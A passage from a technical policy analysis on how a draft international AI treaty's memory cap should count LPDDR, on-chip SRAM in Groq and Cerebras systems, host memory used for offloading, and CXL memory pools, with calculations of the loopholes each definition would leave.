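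Scher and colleagues wanted a threshold that regular people would not cross by accident, and they observe that individuals very rarely own more than 16 H100-equivalents. That is true of processing speed but less true of memory once LPDDR counts, because a keen hobbyist or a small firm could afford fourteen Atlas cards. Read literally, the draft could even cover an ordinary office, because its definition of AI chips includes NPUs, the small AI processors in many recent laptops, and it treats chips in the same place as one cluster however slow their connections are. An office with 81 such laptops, each with 16 GB, would have 1,296 GB in total, which could put it over the threshold.

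The machines that cross the limit this way would also be poorly suited to the secret training the draft is meant to prevent. Sixteen H100s would need two years to reach the banned 10²⁴ operations, and three of Intel's cards would need about 16 years. Huawei says in its manual that the Atlas 300I Duo cannot be used for training at all, though an inspector might not want to rely on that claim.

There is still a good case for counting LPDDR. If it were exempt, an owner could link 24 of Intel's largest cards before reaching the speed limit. The cards would have 11.5 TB of memory, nine times what the draft allows, and the owner could run several copies of a very large model on them without inspection. That would be acceptable only if the treaty limited nothing but training.

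An exemption for LPDDR shared with a CPU, meant to spare desktops and laptops, would soon cover accelerators as well. Each Atlas 300I Duo has 16 CPU cores of its own, and any accelerator designer could add a few.

### Why factory records would not help

HBM is used mainly in AI chips, so a record of the stacks leaving a factory is a good indicator of how many AI chips will follow. A record of LPDDR shipments is a weaker indicator because most LPDDR goes into phones and laptops. TechSpot describes the LPDDR on Intel's card as consumer-oriented DRAM.

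Suppose, for illustration, that manufacturers put 8 GB of LPDDR into each of a billion phones a year, or 8 million TB in total. A 1% discrepancy, the most that the US licence exception for HBM allows, would be 80,000 TB. That is enough for about 167,000 of Intel's largest cards, and about as much memory as 570,000 H200s contain. Inspectors could therefore miss a very large AI programme even if they did everything right.

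Regulators could track only the largest packages, since few phones need them. Tom's Hardware calculates that a 480 GB card requires packages of 24 GB each, which Samsung already sells. With the same number of packages (20), Intel's own 160 GB card needs only 8 GB in each, an ordinary size for a phone. A rule covering only large packages would therefore push designers towards cards with less memory or more packages, and would leave the smaller packages uncounted.

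Exempting LPDDR would also let memory makers switch from HBM to memory that the cap doesn't count. According to Tom's Hardware, HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity per gigabyte as DDR5. If LPDDR is similar to DDR5, a factory that lost HBM orders because of a cap could use the same wafers to make about three times as many gigabytes of LPDDR.

Low-power memory is best counted in the device. LPDDR chips are normally soldered to a board or packaged with the processor, so an inspector can find them as easily as graphics memory. Accelerator makers could also declare how much LPDDR they buy and how many cards they ship. Counting is slightly harder for Intel's chip, because several manufacturers will build cards around it and decide how much memory to fit. A list that used Intel's own figure of 160 GB for every card would miss two thirds of the memory on the largest ones.

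### Counting only the more powerful devices

Since nobody could inspect every phone, a cap needs a rule for which devices to ignore. One option is to count LPDDR only in devices above a certain bandwidth. Micron's phone-type package with 64 data lines delivers 68 GB/s, so a threshold of 1 TB/s would easily exempt phones. It would cover the AI200, Intel's card and the M5 Ultra. But it would miss the previous Mac Studio, which had 819 GB/s of bandwidth and up to 512 GB of memory, as well as the DGX Spark and the Atlas 300I Duo.

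Lowering the threshold to 400 GB/s would catch the Atlas, at 408 GB/s, but also Apple laptops with the M5 Max chip, which has about 600 GB/s, or half the M5 Ultra's bandwidth. Huawei could still argue that the Atlas falls below the threshold because, according to Hardware Corner, the card has two processors with 204 GB/s each that do not combine their bandwidth when they run a model. The rule would have to define "device" as a processor, a card or a whole machine.

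How much these gaps matter again depends on whether the cap measures bandwidth or capacity. A hundred Atlas cards have less bandwidth than nine H200s, so a bandwidth cap could exclude them without much loss. But they have as much memory capacity as 68 H200s, so a capacity cap would need to include them.

A threshold based on processing speed does worse. The H100 has 80 GB of memory, whereas the Atlas has about 680 GB per H100-equivalent of processing speed and Intel's largest card has about 730 GB. LPDDR devices are attractive because they combine a lot of memory with modest speed, so a speed threshold exempts the devices that are most important to count under a capacity cap. Designers could also add memory to a slow chip without reaching the threshold.

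The simplest threshold for a capacity cap is the amount of memory in each device. Suppose a cap ignored every device with less than 64 GB of LPDDR, and required a declaration only when the remaining devices in one place or on one network exceeded 1,280 GB in total. Phones and most laptops would be exempt, including the 81 in the office. Someone with one or two large desktops would have nothing to declare, but someone with eleven 128 GB desktops would. The 48 GB version of the Atlas would also be exempt under this rule, so accelerator cards, which have no household use, should count whatever their size. A design firm with 21 workstations of 64 GB each would have to make a declaration even if it never ran a language model.

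## How should a cap treat memory built into the processor?

The SRAM inside a processor is much faster than low-power memory but holds much less data. Most processors use SRAM only for copies of data that is also in DRAM. But a cap that counted only DRAM would miss the few accelerators that keep an entire language model in SRAM and read little or nothing from DRAM as they generate text.

No ordinary chip has enough SRAM for a large language model, so the operator spreads the weights over many chips. Each chip holds a few of the model's layers, or part of a layer, for as long as the model runs. To produce a token, the first chip combines its input with its weights and passes the results, called activations, to the next chip, and so on to the last. Activations are much smaller than the weights, so the links between chips can be far slower than the memory.

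The KV cache normally has to fit in SRAM as well. When one user's token has moved on to the later chips, the earlier ones are idle unless other users' tokens are waiting. *Cerebras* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026) explains that a chain of 16 stages needs about 16 batches of requests in progress to stay busy. Each batch has its own cache, which takes up SRAM that the weights also need.

### From 576 chips to a single wafer

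The American company Groq designed its first chip to work without external memory. Groq (2024) lists 230 MB of SRAM with 80 TB/s of bandwidth. At 8 bits per weight, a 70-billion-parameter model needs 305 of these chips for its weights alone. *Real-Time AI with Groq's LPU* cites a Groq engineer who said the company ran Llama 2, a model of that size, on 576 chips. The extra chips presumably held caches and activations.

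The Next Platform's *Groq Says It Can Deploy 1 Million AI Inference Chips* describes a demonstration in which a 576-chip machine produced more than 300 tokens a second. One H200 could hold the same model, but its memory bandwidth would limit a single user to 69 tokens a second. At Groq's rating of 215 watts per chip, the 576 chips would draw about 124 kilowatts, though they could serve many users at once.

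NVIDIA took over Groq's technology in December 2025. According to NVIDIA, its Groq 3 LPX rack, which has 256 newer chips, was in full production by August 2026. The cloud company Nebius was the first to adopt it. The rack has 128 GB of SRAM and 12 TB of DDR5 that NVIDIA intends for large models. NVIDIA designed it to work beside a Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, whose GPUs process the prompts and generate text together with the Groq chips. According to Lockwood, the Groq chips can hold the experts of a mixture-of-experts model, or a small draft model that predicts the next few tokens for a larger model to check.

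The best independent speed figure comes from a test of this rack by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, as reported by NVIDIA. The rack generated 3,400 tokens a second running Gemma 4, a 31-billion-parameter model, with a context of 100,000 tokens. At that rate, 10,000 tokens of reasoning take about three seconds.

Cerebras, another American company, builds a processor from a whole wafer, the disc of silicon that manufacturers normally cut into many chips. Its WSE-3 has 44 GB of SRAM. Cerebras' *The Wafer-Scale Advantage* describes this memory as spread evenly across the surface, with a bandwidth of 21 PB/s (21,000 TB/s). Xie and colleagues report that Cerebras runs the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on four wafers.

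Cerebras (2026) introduced a faster version in August, the WSE-3 Turbo, and a rack, the CS-4, that holds three. Cerebras gives its speed as over 4,400 tokens a second for one user on GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model. Xie, Shan and Chu (2026), in *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4*, expect nearly 4,000 on frontier models, and put the previous system at 2,000. That looks optimistic, because Cerebras's own second-quarter report gives 750 tokens a second for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Even 750 is several times the 100 or so that Xie and colleagues consider realistic for NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs.

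OpenAI has agreed to buy 750 megawatts of Cerebras capacity between 2026 and 2028. In November 2026 Cerebras still lacked the capacity for a broad rollout of OpenAI's fastest service, according to CNA's *Cerebras shares jump 17% on upbeat annual forecast, easing AI jitters* (2026). *Cerebras Quartalszahlen* reports that a shortage of data centres had delayed the OpenAI project. Cerebras had contracted for 700 megawatts of data-centre power by the end of 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Rival Cerebras Rallies 13% After-Hours* (2026). Cerebras machines could therefore soon be too numerous for a treaty to ignore.

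### A third of an H200, or 4,400 of them

The table converts each machine into H200s by SRAM capacity, by SRAM bandwidth and by TPP, the US measure of processing speed.

| Machine | SRAM | Bandwidth | H200s by capacity | H200s by bandwidth | H200s by processing speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 576 first-generation Groq chips | 132 GB | 46,000 TB/s | 0.9 | 9,600 | 218 |
| NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX rack | 128 GB | 38,000 TB/s | 0.9 | 8,000 | 159 |
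| Cerebras WSE-3 | 44 GB | 21,000 TB/s | 0.3 | 4,400 | 16 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 Turbo | 44 GB | 43,200 TB/s | 0.3 | 9,000 | 32 |

Blockchain.News' *NVIDIA Unveils Groq 3 LPX Rack System for Ultra-Low Latency AI Inference* is the source for the LPX rack's processing speed of 315 thousand trillion operations per second. The table assumes that these are 8-bit operations.

A WSE-3 counts as about a third of an H200 if the cap measures memory capacity, and as about 4,400 H200s if it measures bandwidth. A definition limited to DRAM would not count the wafer at all. If that definition also covers host memory, it would count the 6 TB of DDR5 in a supporting server, which Cerebras uses for KV caches that do not fit on the wafer. The system would then count as 43 H200s based entirely on its slowest memory.

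The difference is just as large when an operator adds one LPX rack to a Vera Rubin NVL72. Counting the rack's SRAM raises the pair's fast memory capacity by only 0.6%, from 20.74 TB to 20.86 TB. But it multiplies the pair's bandwidth by about 25 if each Rubin GPU has the 22 TB/s that CRN reported, or by about 29 if each has the 19.2 TB/s that NVIDIA now lists.

OpenAI's contract illustrates the effect on a national total. If CS-4 racks used all 750 megawatts, at about 130 kilowatts each, they would contain about 17,300 wafers. A capacity cap would count those wafers as 5,400 H200s, while a bandwidth cap would count them as more than 150 million.

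Bandwidth greatly overstates the wafers' performance. Cerebras advertises about 2,000 times the memory bandwidth of NVIDIA's Rubin GPU but claims to be only up to 30 times faster than GPUs. One reason is that the wafer can't do arithmetic fast enough to keep up with the data it can read. The WSE-3 can perform only about 0.74 operations for each byte it can read, whereas decode for a single user needs about two operations per byte at 8 bits per weight. It could therefore use at most 37% of its rated bandwidth on that work, even with no delay between wafers.

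A wafer's bandwidth also depends on how it is run. According to Xie, Shan and Chu, the CS-4 uses the same 5-nanometre wafer as its predecessor, and Cerebras doubled the bandwidth by supplying more power and doubling the clock speed. An inspector would need to know a wafer's clock speed as well as its model.

### How much silicon a model would need

If SRAM could replace HBM at a reasonable cost, a cap on DRAM would achieve very little. The area that SRAM takes up makes that unlikely. Assume that the cell storing one bit occupies 0.021 square micrometres, about right for a 5-nanometre process. The calculation for one gigabyte is then

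8 billion bits × 0.021 µm² = 168 mm²

A model with a trillion parameters at 8 bits each takes 1 TB of memory, and the bare memory cells alone would cover 168,000 mm². The largest chip that standard equipment can print is 858 mm², so the cells would fill 196 of these chips. The extra bits needed for error correction would push the number above 200. Neither count includes the circuits for reading the memory or doing arithmetic.

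Real products need much more area per gigabyte. Xie and colleagues say that half of the WSE-3's 46,225 mm² is SRAM, which comes to about 525 mm² per gigabyte. HBM3E needs only about 40 mm² of silicon per gigabyte, based on twelve layers in a 36 GB stack and the 121 mm² footprint of Micron's stack. DRAM is also cheaper per bit than SRAM.

| Memory unit | Capacity | Units needed for 1 TB |
|---|---|---|
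| First Groq chip | 0.23 GB | 4,348 |
| Groq 3 chip | 0.5 GB | 2,000 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 44 GB | 23 |
| NVIDIA H200 | 141 GB | 8 |
| NVIDIA Rubin GPU | 288 GB | 4 |

These numbers leave no room for caches. A 128,000-token conversation with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 needs a 42.9 GB cache at 16 bits, which would nearly fill a wafer's memory. Newer models compress their caches, but Xie, Shan and Chu still estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, needs about 20 wafers with a one-million-token context and about 40 to serve 256 requests at once. Forty would cost over $20 million. According to Xie and colleagues, the price of 24 wafer systems would buy five racks of NVIDIA's GB300s, with 20 TB of HBM in each rack. That is about 95 times as much memory as the wafers have.

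Replacing HBM with memory built into the processor would be expensive across a large data centre. The 758 H200s that fit within the US data-centre threshold have 107 TB of memory, and matching that would take about 2,430 wafers. Xie and colleagues estimate that the parts for each wafer's system cost $450,000, which brings the total to over $1 billion.

But a party could keep prompts and caches on HBM accelerators and move only part of text generation to SRAM chips, as NVIDIA does with the LPX rack. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive at the time, said Groq chips could make up to a quarter of the chips in an installation, according to More Than Moore's *NVIDIA Introduces Groq LP30 and LPX Nodes*. A bandwidth cap that counted only HBM would miss most of such a system's speed.

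SRAM chips can also be made without the factories that inspectors of an HBM cap would watch. Cerebras says it doesn't use HBM, the newest 3-nanometre process, or CoWoS, the main packaging method for joining HBM to processors. Groq made its first chip on a 14-nanometre process, and SemiAnalysis puts the chip's area at about 725 mm². A country cut off from HBM and modern chip factories could still build machines with such chips, though they would be large and use a lot of power. Inspectors would have to look for the chips in the records of factories that make processors.

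### What stacking could change

Smaller manufacturing processes no longer make room for much more SRAM. Cerebras's wafers went from 18 GB of SRAM at 16 nanometres to 40 GB at 7 and only 44 GB at 5. Xie and colleagues report that SRAM cells do not shrink in the most common 3-nanometre process. Gear Live reports that Cerebras has no spare area on the wafer, so more SRAM would mean fewer cores.

Designers can still fit more SRAM into each package by stacking it. NVIDIA plans to bond extra layers of SRAM onto a later Groq chip, the LP40. Four added layers of 858 mm² each, at the WSE-3's 525 mm² per gigabyte, would hold about 6.5 GB, or thirteen times as much as a Groq 3 chip. A 1 TB model would then need around 150 packages instead of 2,000. The memory would take up the same total silicon area, so stacking would not remove the main cost, but it would reduce the number of links between chips and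 therefore the delay for each token.

Cerebras' *Ultrafast Frontier Inference* (2026) announces that the CS-6, two generations after the current system, will have DRAM stacked on the wafer, to fit the same models into a system about a tenth of the size. According to ServeTheHome, this would be the first DRAM on a Cerebras wafer. A definition that includes DRAM bonded to a processor would cover it, so a cap could ignore every wafer that Cerebras sells today but count a large part of the memory in their successors. Any definition based on DRAM would exclude stacked SRAM, however much of it a package contained.

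### Training needs memory outside the wafer

Training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter as a rule of thumb, so a WSE-3's 44 GB of built-in memory is only enough to train models of fewer than 3 billion parameters. Cerebras therefore keeps the weights of larger models in external memory during training and sends them to the wafer layer by layer. Cerebras (2024) offers 1.5 TB, 12 TB or 1.2 PB of this memory, and says the system can train models of up to 24 trillion parameters. By the same rule of thumb, a model of that size needs 384 TB, which only the largest option can hold.

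The wafer's external connection carries only 150 GB/s, far too little for generating text with weights sent from outside. Sending the 140 GB of weights of a 70-billion-parameter model takes almost a second, which would limit one user to about one token per second. The connection limits training less because the wafer can apply each weight to a huge number of tokens before it needs the next. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, a batch of a million tokens would take the WSE-3 at least 27 seconds of arithmetic, while bringing the weights in twice and sending the corrections out would take around three seconds.

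Counting only SRAM would thus give 44 GB for a training system with up to 1.2 PB of external memory, as much as 8,500 H200s have. The cap's rule for host memory and shared pools would determine whether it included that external memory.

### Why a cap cannot count all SRAM

Counting all SRAM would include the caches of nearly every processor. If a billion phones each had 10 MB (an illustrative figure), they would have 10,000 TB in total, equal to the SRAM on about 227,000 Cerebras wafers. This approach would also count the same data twice, because a cache mostly holds copies of data already in DRAM.

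A minimum size per chip would exempt phones. A threshold of 1 GB would easily cover the WSE-3 but miss the Groq 3 chip, which has 500 MB. A threshold of 200 MB would cover both generations of Groq chips, but it would also cover some ordinary processors. Xie and colleagues put the SRAM in a typical large processor in the hundreds of megabytes. Designers could also make smaller chips and link more of them to stay under the threshold.

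A treaty could instead count SRAM only where it serves as the main memory for a model. A laboratory could run a standard model on the chip and measure how much data the chip reads from DRAM for each token. A GPU would read most of the model's weights from DRAM, while a Groq or Cerebras machine would read almost none. This test would not depend on the chip's size, and a maker could not get its SRAM classified as a cache by adding DDR5 to the rack.

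Negotiators would then need a conversion weight, because a gigabyte of SRAM is worth much more than a gigabyte of HBM to an operator who wants fast answers. It is hard to say how much more. For the WSE-3, the weight would be about 50 if based on processing speed and about 14,000 if based on bandwidth. The price comparison with the GB300 racks gives about 95. A weight of 50 would count a WSE-3 as 16 H200s and an LPX rack as 45, although the rack has the processing speed of 159 H200s. Weighted gigabytes would also no longer show how large a model a party could load.

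### Using a limit on processing speed

The simplest solution is probably to leave SRAM out of the memory cap and rely on a separate limit on processing speed. Such a limit is a poor substitute for a memory cap on HBM accelerators, but it works better for SRAM machines, which have a lot of processing power for each gigabyte of memory. Within the US threshold of 12 million TPP, an operator could have 48 WSE-3s with a total of 2.1 TB of SRAM, or enough H200s to hold 107 TB of HBM.

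The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues already has a suitable limit in its speed threshold of 16 H100s. That is equal to 26 Groq 3 chips, which together hold 13 GB of SRAM. One WSE-3 would fall about 1% below the threshold, and one WSE-3 Turbo would be well above it. The largest SRAM machine an owner could run undeclared would therefore be one WSE-3, which could hold a 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits per weight. The treaty's memory threshold of 1,280 GB, by contrast, would not apply until an owner had 30 WSE-3s.

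The cap has to apply to whole machines. A Groq 3 chip has a TPP of about 9,800, well under the January 2026 export rule's limit of 21,000 per chip, and its SRAM doesn't count toward the rule's other limit, on total DRAM bandwidth. So each of the 256 chips in an LPX rack could meet both numerical limits.

It also has to specify how to measure speed. Cerebras advertises 125 thousand trillion operations per second for the WSE-3, but according to Xie and colleagues this figure assumes that the wafer can skip seven out of every eight operations because they involve zeros. Without that assumption the figure is 15.6 thousand trillion, which is the basis for equating one wafer with 16 H200s in the table. With the advertised figure, one wafer would equal 126 H200s.

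A speed limit would still understate what SRAM machines can do in the work they do best. Large AI developers might use most of their SRAM chips for a few tasks in which each step must wait for the last, such as running a software agent that writes code, tests it and tries again. Two parties with the same TPP could then get very different amounts of this work done in a day. A treaty meant to limit how fast such agents work would need a tighter speed limit for SRAM machines than for other accelerators.

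## Should server memory and shared memory pools count?

Unlike SRAM, host memory (the CPU's DRAM) has a large capacity, with terabytes in some servers, but the accelerator's link to it is usually slow. It is also much cheaper than HBM. *Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference through CPU-GPU Hybrid Design* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) puts DDR5 at about $3 per gigabyte and HBM at about $30. The lower price already gives AI companies a reason to use host memory, and a cap that left it out would give them another.

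Offloading keeps part of a model or its working data in host memory and moves it to the accelerator when needed. How much this slows the work depends on the link between the two and on how often the accelerator needs the data. A slow link can have surprisingly little effect on training, but it usually makes text generation too slow unless the CPU does some of the computation.

### How a training run moves into host memory

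Ren, Rajbhandari and colleagues (2021) explain in *ZeRO-Offload* what the usual 16 bytes per parameter hold during training. Two bytes hold the weight the GPU computes with, and two hold its gradient, the correction computed from the latest batch of text. The other twelve are for the optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into new weights, and hold a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages based on past gradients. The GPU uses the two-byte weights throughout each training step, but the optimizer needs its twelve bytes only once, at the end of the step.

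ZeRO-Offload therefore keeps only the two-byte weights on the GPU. The GPU runs a batch of text through the model, computes the gradients and sends them to host memory. The CPU then updates the precise weights and running averages there, and sends new two-byte weights back to the GPU. Each step moves about four bytes per parameter across the link, regardless of batch size. The CPU can usually keep up because its work depends only on the size of the model, while the GPU's work also grows with the batch.

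Ren and colleagues trained a model of 13 billion parameters on one NVIDIA V100, an older GPU with 32 GB of HBM, by offloading most of the training state to host memory. Without offloading, the limit was about 1.4 billion parameters. At 16 bytes per parameter, the larger model needs 208 GB, seven eighths of which was in host memory. Counting only HBM would have put the job at 32 GB.

The GPU still had to hold every weight, which limited the size of the model. In *ZeRO-Infinity*, Rajbhandari, Ruwase and colleagues (2021) removed that limit by also moving the weights to host memory or flash drives. They report that one server with 16 V100s could fine-tune a trillion-parameter model. They count 20 bytes per parameter, so the model needed about 20 TB. The server had 0.5 TB of HBM, 1.5 TB of host memory and 28 TB of flash, so most of that data had to be in flash, which even a cap on all DRAM would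 not count.

Moving the weights puts more load on the link. In the first pass through the model, the GPU performs two operations per weight for each token, and each weight takes up two bytes. Every byte that crosses the link therefore gives the GPU one operation to do for each token in the batch. The GPU can work without waiting if it computes one layer while the next is arriving, and if

tokens per batch ≥ GPU operations per second ÷ link speed in bytes per second

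Rajbhandari and colleagues assume that a V100 achieves 70 trillion operations per second. At that speed, a batch of 1,024 tokens would need about 70 GB/s from the GPU's link to server memory, but the actual link delivered about 12 GB/s. They solved this by having each GPU fetch a different slice of every layer over its own link, then exchange slices over the faster connections between GPUs. This raised the total for a 16-GPU server to about 48 GB/s, and 64 such servers reached over 3 TB/s. The other solution is a larger batch, which lowers the bandwidth needed.

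### One GPU, 120 billion parameters

Lian, Ruwase and colleagues (2025), in *SuperOffload*, adapted offloading to the much faster link in NVIDIA's GH200, which connects an H100-type GPU (96 GB of HBM) to a CPU (up to 480 GB of LPDDR). The link, NVLink-C2C, carries 450 GB/s each way, about seven times as much as PCIe 5.0. The GPU alone could train a model of 3.5 billion parameters. ZeRO-Offload raised that to 15 billion and SuperOffload to 25 billion.

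Training with SuperOffload was up to 67% faster than keeping everything on the GPU, although people usually expect offloading to slow training down. The CPU updated the weights while the GPU did other work. The GPU also had more free memory for intermediate results that it would otherwise have had to discard and recompute.

Even with the fast link, ZeRO-Offload left the GPU idle for 40–50% of each step, partly because the CPU waited for all the gradients and checked them before updating any weights. SuperOffload lets the CPU start early and undo its work if the check fails. In a long run with a model of 175 billion parameters, the CPU had to undo its work 93 times in 79,000 steps after the initial phase. Small transfers also reduced the link's speed to as little as 50 GB/s, so SuperOffload sends data in blocks of 64 MB. An inspector therefore could not tell from a link's rated speed how much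 of that speed the owner's software could use.

*MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) keeps no permanent part of the model on the GPU. The host sends one layer at a time, which the GPU uses and then discards. During the backward pass, the GPU receives the layers again and returns their gradients, and the CPU updates the weights. Two buffers let the next layer arrive while the GPU is computing the current one. Without them, training was 31% slower. In one test, adding layers grew a model from 7.6 billion to 43 billion parameters, while the space reserved for weights on the GPU stayed at 3.83 GB.

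MegaTrain trained models of up to 120 billion parameters on one H200 with 1.5 TB of host memory. It needs at least 12 bytes per parameter, or 1,440 GB for the largest model, so the host memory was almost full. That model was a mixture of experts, and the largest ordinary model had 72 billion parameters. Some of the memory figures look too low. Yuan and colleagues report 418 GB for the model with 43 billion parameters, which should need at least 516 GB at 12 bytes per parameter. *Horizon-LM* (2026) reports the same maximum on the same hardware and describes its method in very similar terms, so it may not be independent confirmation.

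The H200 in this test had only a PCIe link. Yuan and colleagues call it fifth-generation in one place and fourth-generation in another, and give about 26 GB/s as the practical speed of fourth-generation PCIe. That is about 0.5% of the H200's HBM bandwidth, but it can be enough if the batch is large. By the formula above, a GPU performing 990 trillion operations per second would need about 38,000 tokens per batch at 26 GB/s. In one series of GH200 tests, every MegaTrain batch had more than 130,000 tokens.

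These results weaken the memory limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. If "accelerator memory" means only HBM, the limit of 1,280 GB allows an undeclared cluster to train a model with about 80 billion parameters without offloading. MegaTrain trained a larger model on a single machine with 141 GB of HBM. If the term also includes host memory, that machine's total is 1,641 GB, and its owner would have to declare it.

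But training also requires a lot of computation. MegaTrain sustained roughly 250 trillion operations per second on a GH200. At that speed, one GPU would need 15 months to reach the 10²² operations at which the draft treaty requires approval, and more than 120 years to reach the banned 10²⁴. Offloading helps much more with fine-tuning. Training an ordinary 120-billion-parameter model on another 100 million tokens takes about 7 × 10¹⁹ operations, or a little over three days on that GPU. A treaty meant to stop people from altering large open-weight models would therefore have to account for host memory.

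### Running a model from host memory

A slow link is tolerable in training because the batches are large, but answering a single user doesn't provide a large batch. *KTransformers* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes software that avoids most of the transfer by letting the CPU do part of the calculation.

Splitting a model between the GPU and host memory works best for mixture-of-experts models. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, about 654 billion of them in experts, according to slides summarising *KTransformers*. KTransformers stores these experts in host memory and everything else on the GPU. In each layer, the GPU works out which experts the token needs and sends the token's intermediate results to the CPU, which runs the experts and sends back their output. The link between the GPU and CPU carries only these results, which are tiny compared with the weights.

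The speed then depends mainly on how fast the CPU can read its own memory. According to Wang and colleagues, KTransformers generates about 16 tokens a second with DeepSeek-V3 at 4 bits per weight. They calculate that it reads about 221 GB/s from host memory, half of what its server's DDR5 could deliver. Their own system reached 28 tokens a second at 4 bits and 21.5 at the original 8 bits. It ran on a server with two fairly modest CPUs and one or two RTX 5090 gaming cards.

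By their count, the model uses 20.4 billion expert parameters per token. At 8 bits per parameter and 21.5 tokens a second, the CPUs were reading about 440 GB/s of expert weights. If the GPU had fetched those weights over PCIe 5.0, it could have generated at most three tokens a second, so a count based on the link's bandwidth would miss most of this speed. An HBM-only count would put the machine at zero, although holding the whole model in HBM would take five H200s.

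Wang and colleagues handle prompts in the opposite way. Their system streams the experts across the link to the GPU, which can use each one many times because a long prompt has thousands of tokens. Moving 654 GB over PCIe 5.0 takes about ten seconds, and the system processed a prompt of 32,000 tokens within 30 seconds, so the transfers could run during the computation. *Efficient CPU-GPU collaborative MoE inference via Adaptive Expert Assignment* (2026) describes Apex, an extension of KTransformers that makes this choice separately for each expert at run time. Apex bases the choice on the number of tokens waiting for the expert and its own measurements of CPU, GPU and transfer times.

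These systems work better for a few simultaneous users than for many, because a batch of tokens from different users needs more of the model's experts. The abstract of *KTransformers* recommends the approach especially for small numbers of simultaneous requests. LMSYS's *Accelerating Hybrid Inference in SGLang with KTransformers CPU Kernels* (2025) presents it as a way to run trillion-parameter models on one machine for research and private use. A company with millions of customers would still want HBM for most of its work.

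Model designers could change this by creating parts that need very little bandwidth. DeepSeek's Engram, published in 2026, gives a language model a large table of stored patterns for short sequences of words. The model reads only a few rows for each token. The choice of rows depends on the text and not on the results of earlier layers, so the machine can start fetching them before it needs them. DeepSeek reported almost no loss of speed with the table in host memory. If this approach spreads, a growing share of each model's parameters could sit outside HBM, even in large commercial services.

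### Conversations that are waiting

The KV cache is harder to offload while the model is generating text, because the GPU uses all of it for every token. But the cache can stay in host memory while the user is reading, typing or doing something else, which takes up much of a conversation.

The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 needs a 42.9 GB cache for a conversation of 128,000 tokens. When the user comes back, an H200 can reload the cache from host memory over PCIe 5.0 in about 0.7 seconds. Without the saved cache, the GPU would have to process the whole conversation again, which would take at least nine seconds at its peak 8-bit speed. A server with 1.5 TB of host memory can hold nearly 35 such caches, while the H200's HBM can hold one alongside the model's 8-bit weights.

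Host memory therefore lets an operator keep many more long conversations open, but it doesn't increase the number the GPU can process at once. The gain could be large for software agents that often pause while another program runs.

### Is memory on a fast link still host memory?

The table compares four links. The training column applies the formula above to a GPU that performs 990 trillion operations per second, the figure Lian and colleagues give for the GH200. The last column gives the ceiling for one user if the GPU fetches DeepSeek-V3's experts at 8 bits instead of leaving them to the CPU.

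| Link | Speed each way | Time to reload a 42.9 GB cache | Tokens per batch to hide the transfer in training | Tokens per second when fetching experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe 4.0, 16 lanes | 32 GB/s | 1.3 seconds | 31,000 | 1.6 |
| PCIe 5.0, 16 lanes | 64 GB/s | 0.7 seconds | 15,000 | 3 |
| NVLink-C2C in the GH200 | 450 GB/s | 0.1 seconds | 2,200 | 22 |
| NVIDIA's link in Vera Rubin machines, if its rating covers both directions | 900 GB/s | 0.05 seconds | 1,100 | 44 |

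Rubin GPUs are much faster than the GPU in this calculation, so they would need larger batches than the last row suggests. All the figures also depend on the link running at full speed.

Host memory connected over PCIe stores data the GPU will need later, but with NVIDIA's direct links the GPU can use host memory almost like a slower part of its own. The LPDDR in a GH200 delivers up to about 500 GB/s, and the 450 GB/s link to the GPU reduces that only slightly. The LPDDR on Huawei's Atlas 300I Duo is slower, at 408 GB/s, yet a count of attached DRAM would include the Atlas card's LPDDR and leave out the GH200's.

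A designer could exploit that difference by attaching an accelerator's LPDDR to a small CPU and connecting the CPU to the accelerator with a fast link. Under the January 2026 US export rule, that LPDDR still counts towards DRAM bandwidth if the link is inside the accelerator's package. Lian and colleagues describe the GH200's CPU and GPU as sharing a package. If regulators agreed, they would count about 4,500 GB/s of DRAM bandwidth for the GH200 instead of about 4,000 GB/s.

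A more sensible criterion would be how fast the accelerator can read the memory. A treaty could treat host memory as attached memory if that speed exceeded, say, 200 GB/s. A laboratory could measure this speed without deciding where one package ends and another begins. The threshold would include the GH200 and Vera Rubin machines and exclude ordinary PCIe 5.0 cards. But PCIe speed doubles with each generation, so PCIe 7.0 cards would cross the threshold too, and negotiators would have to revise it.

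### Borrowing memory from a pool

Host memory at least belongs to one server, but with CXL, a server can also use memory from a separate box of DDR5 modules that several servers share. Software divides the box's memory into slices and assigns each slice to a server, whose operating system treats it as additional memory. When the server no longer needs the slice, the software can assign it to another server. Later versions of the CXL standard also let several servers read the same slice at once.

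CPUs usually wait about 100 nanoseconds for data from their own DRAM and a few hundred for data from a CXL device, or longer if the signal has to pass through a switch. The extra delay matters for programs that jump between many small pieces of data, but much less for moving a large KV cache, because the transfer itself takes far longer. Bandwidth is the tighter limit, because a 16-lane PCIe 5.0 connection has only about 5% of the bandwidth of a Vera CPU's own memory.

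A pool would be a natural place to store the caches of waiting conversations. A 10 TB pool could hold about 230 of the 42.9 GB caches, and one link could reload about 90 a minute. Any server connected to the pool could continue any conversation, so the operator would not have to send a returning user to the same machine.

Even training could use a pool if the batches were large enough. At MegaTrain's 12 bytes per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 840 GB, which would take about 13 seconds to transfer once over a 64 GB/s link. One GPU running at 250 trillion operations per second would take about four and a half minutes to process a batch of 160,000 tokens. The software could therefore read the data from the pool and write it back several times per batch without making the batch take much longer, as long as the transfers happened while the GPU was computing.

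These are calculations, not measurements. CXL pools are probably still rare in AI data centres. ZeRO-Offload, SuperOffload, MegaTrain and KTransformers all use memory in the same machines as their GPUs, and an operator that needs more memory can often add modules to those machines before it has to buy a pool.

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 builds the memory pool into the AI system itself. It connects 384 Ascend accelerators and their CPUs over Huawei's own network. Software combines the CPUs' DRAM into one pool, which any of the accelerators can use for KV caches or model weights. A treaty that mentioned only CXL would miss this pool. Counting each CPU's memory as host memory would include it without a separate rule for pools.

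### Counting a pool once

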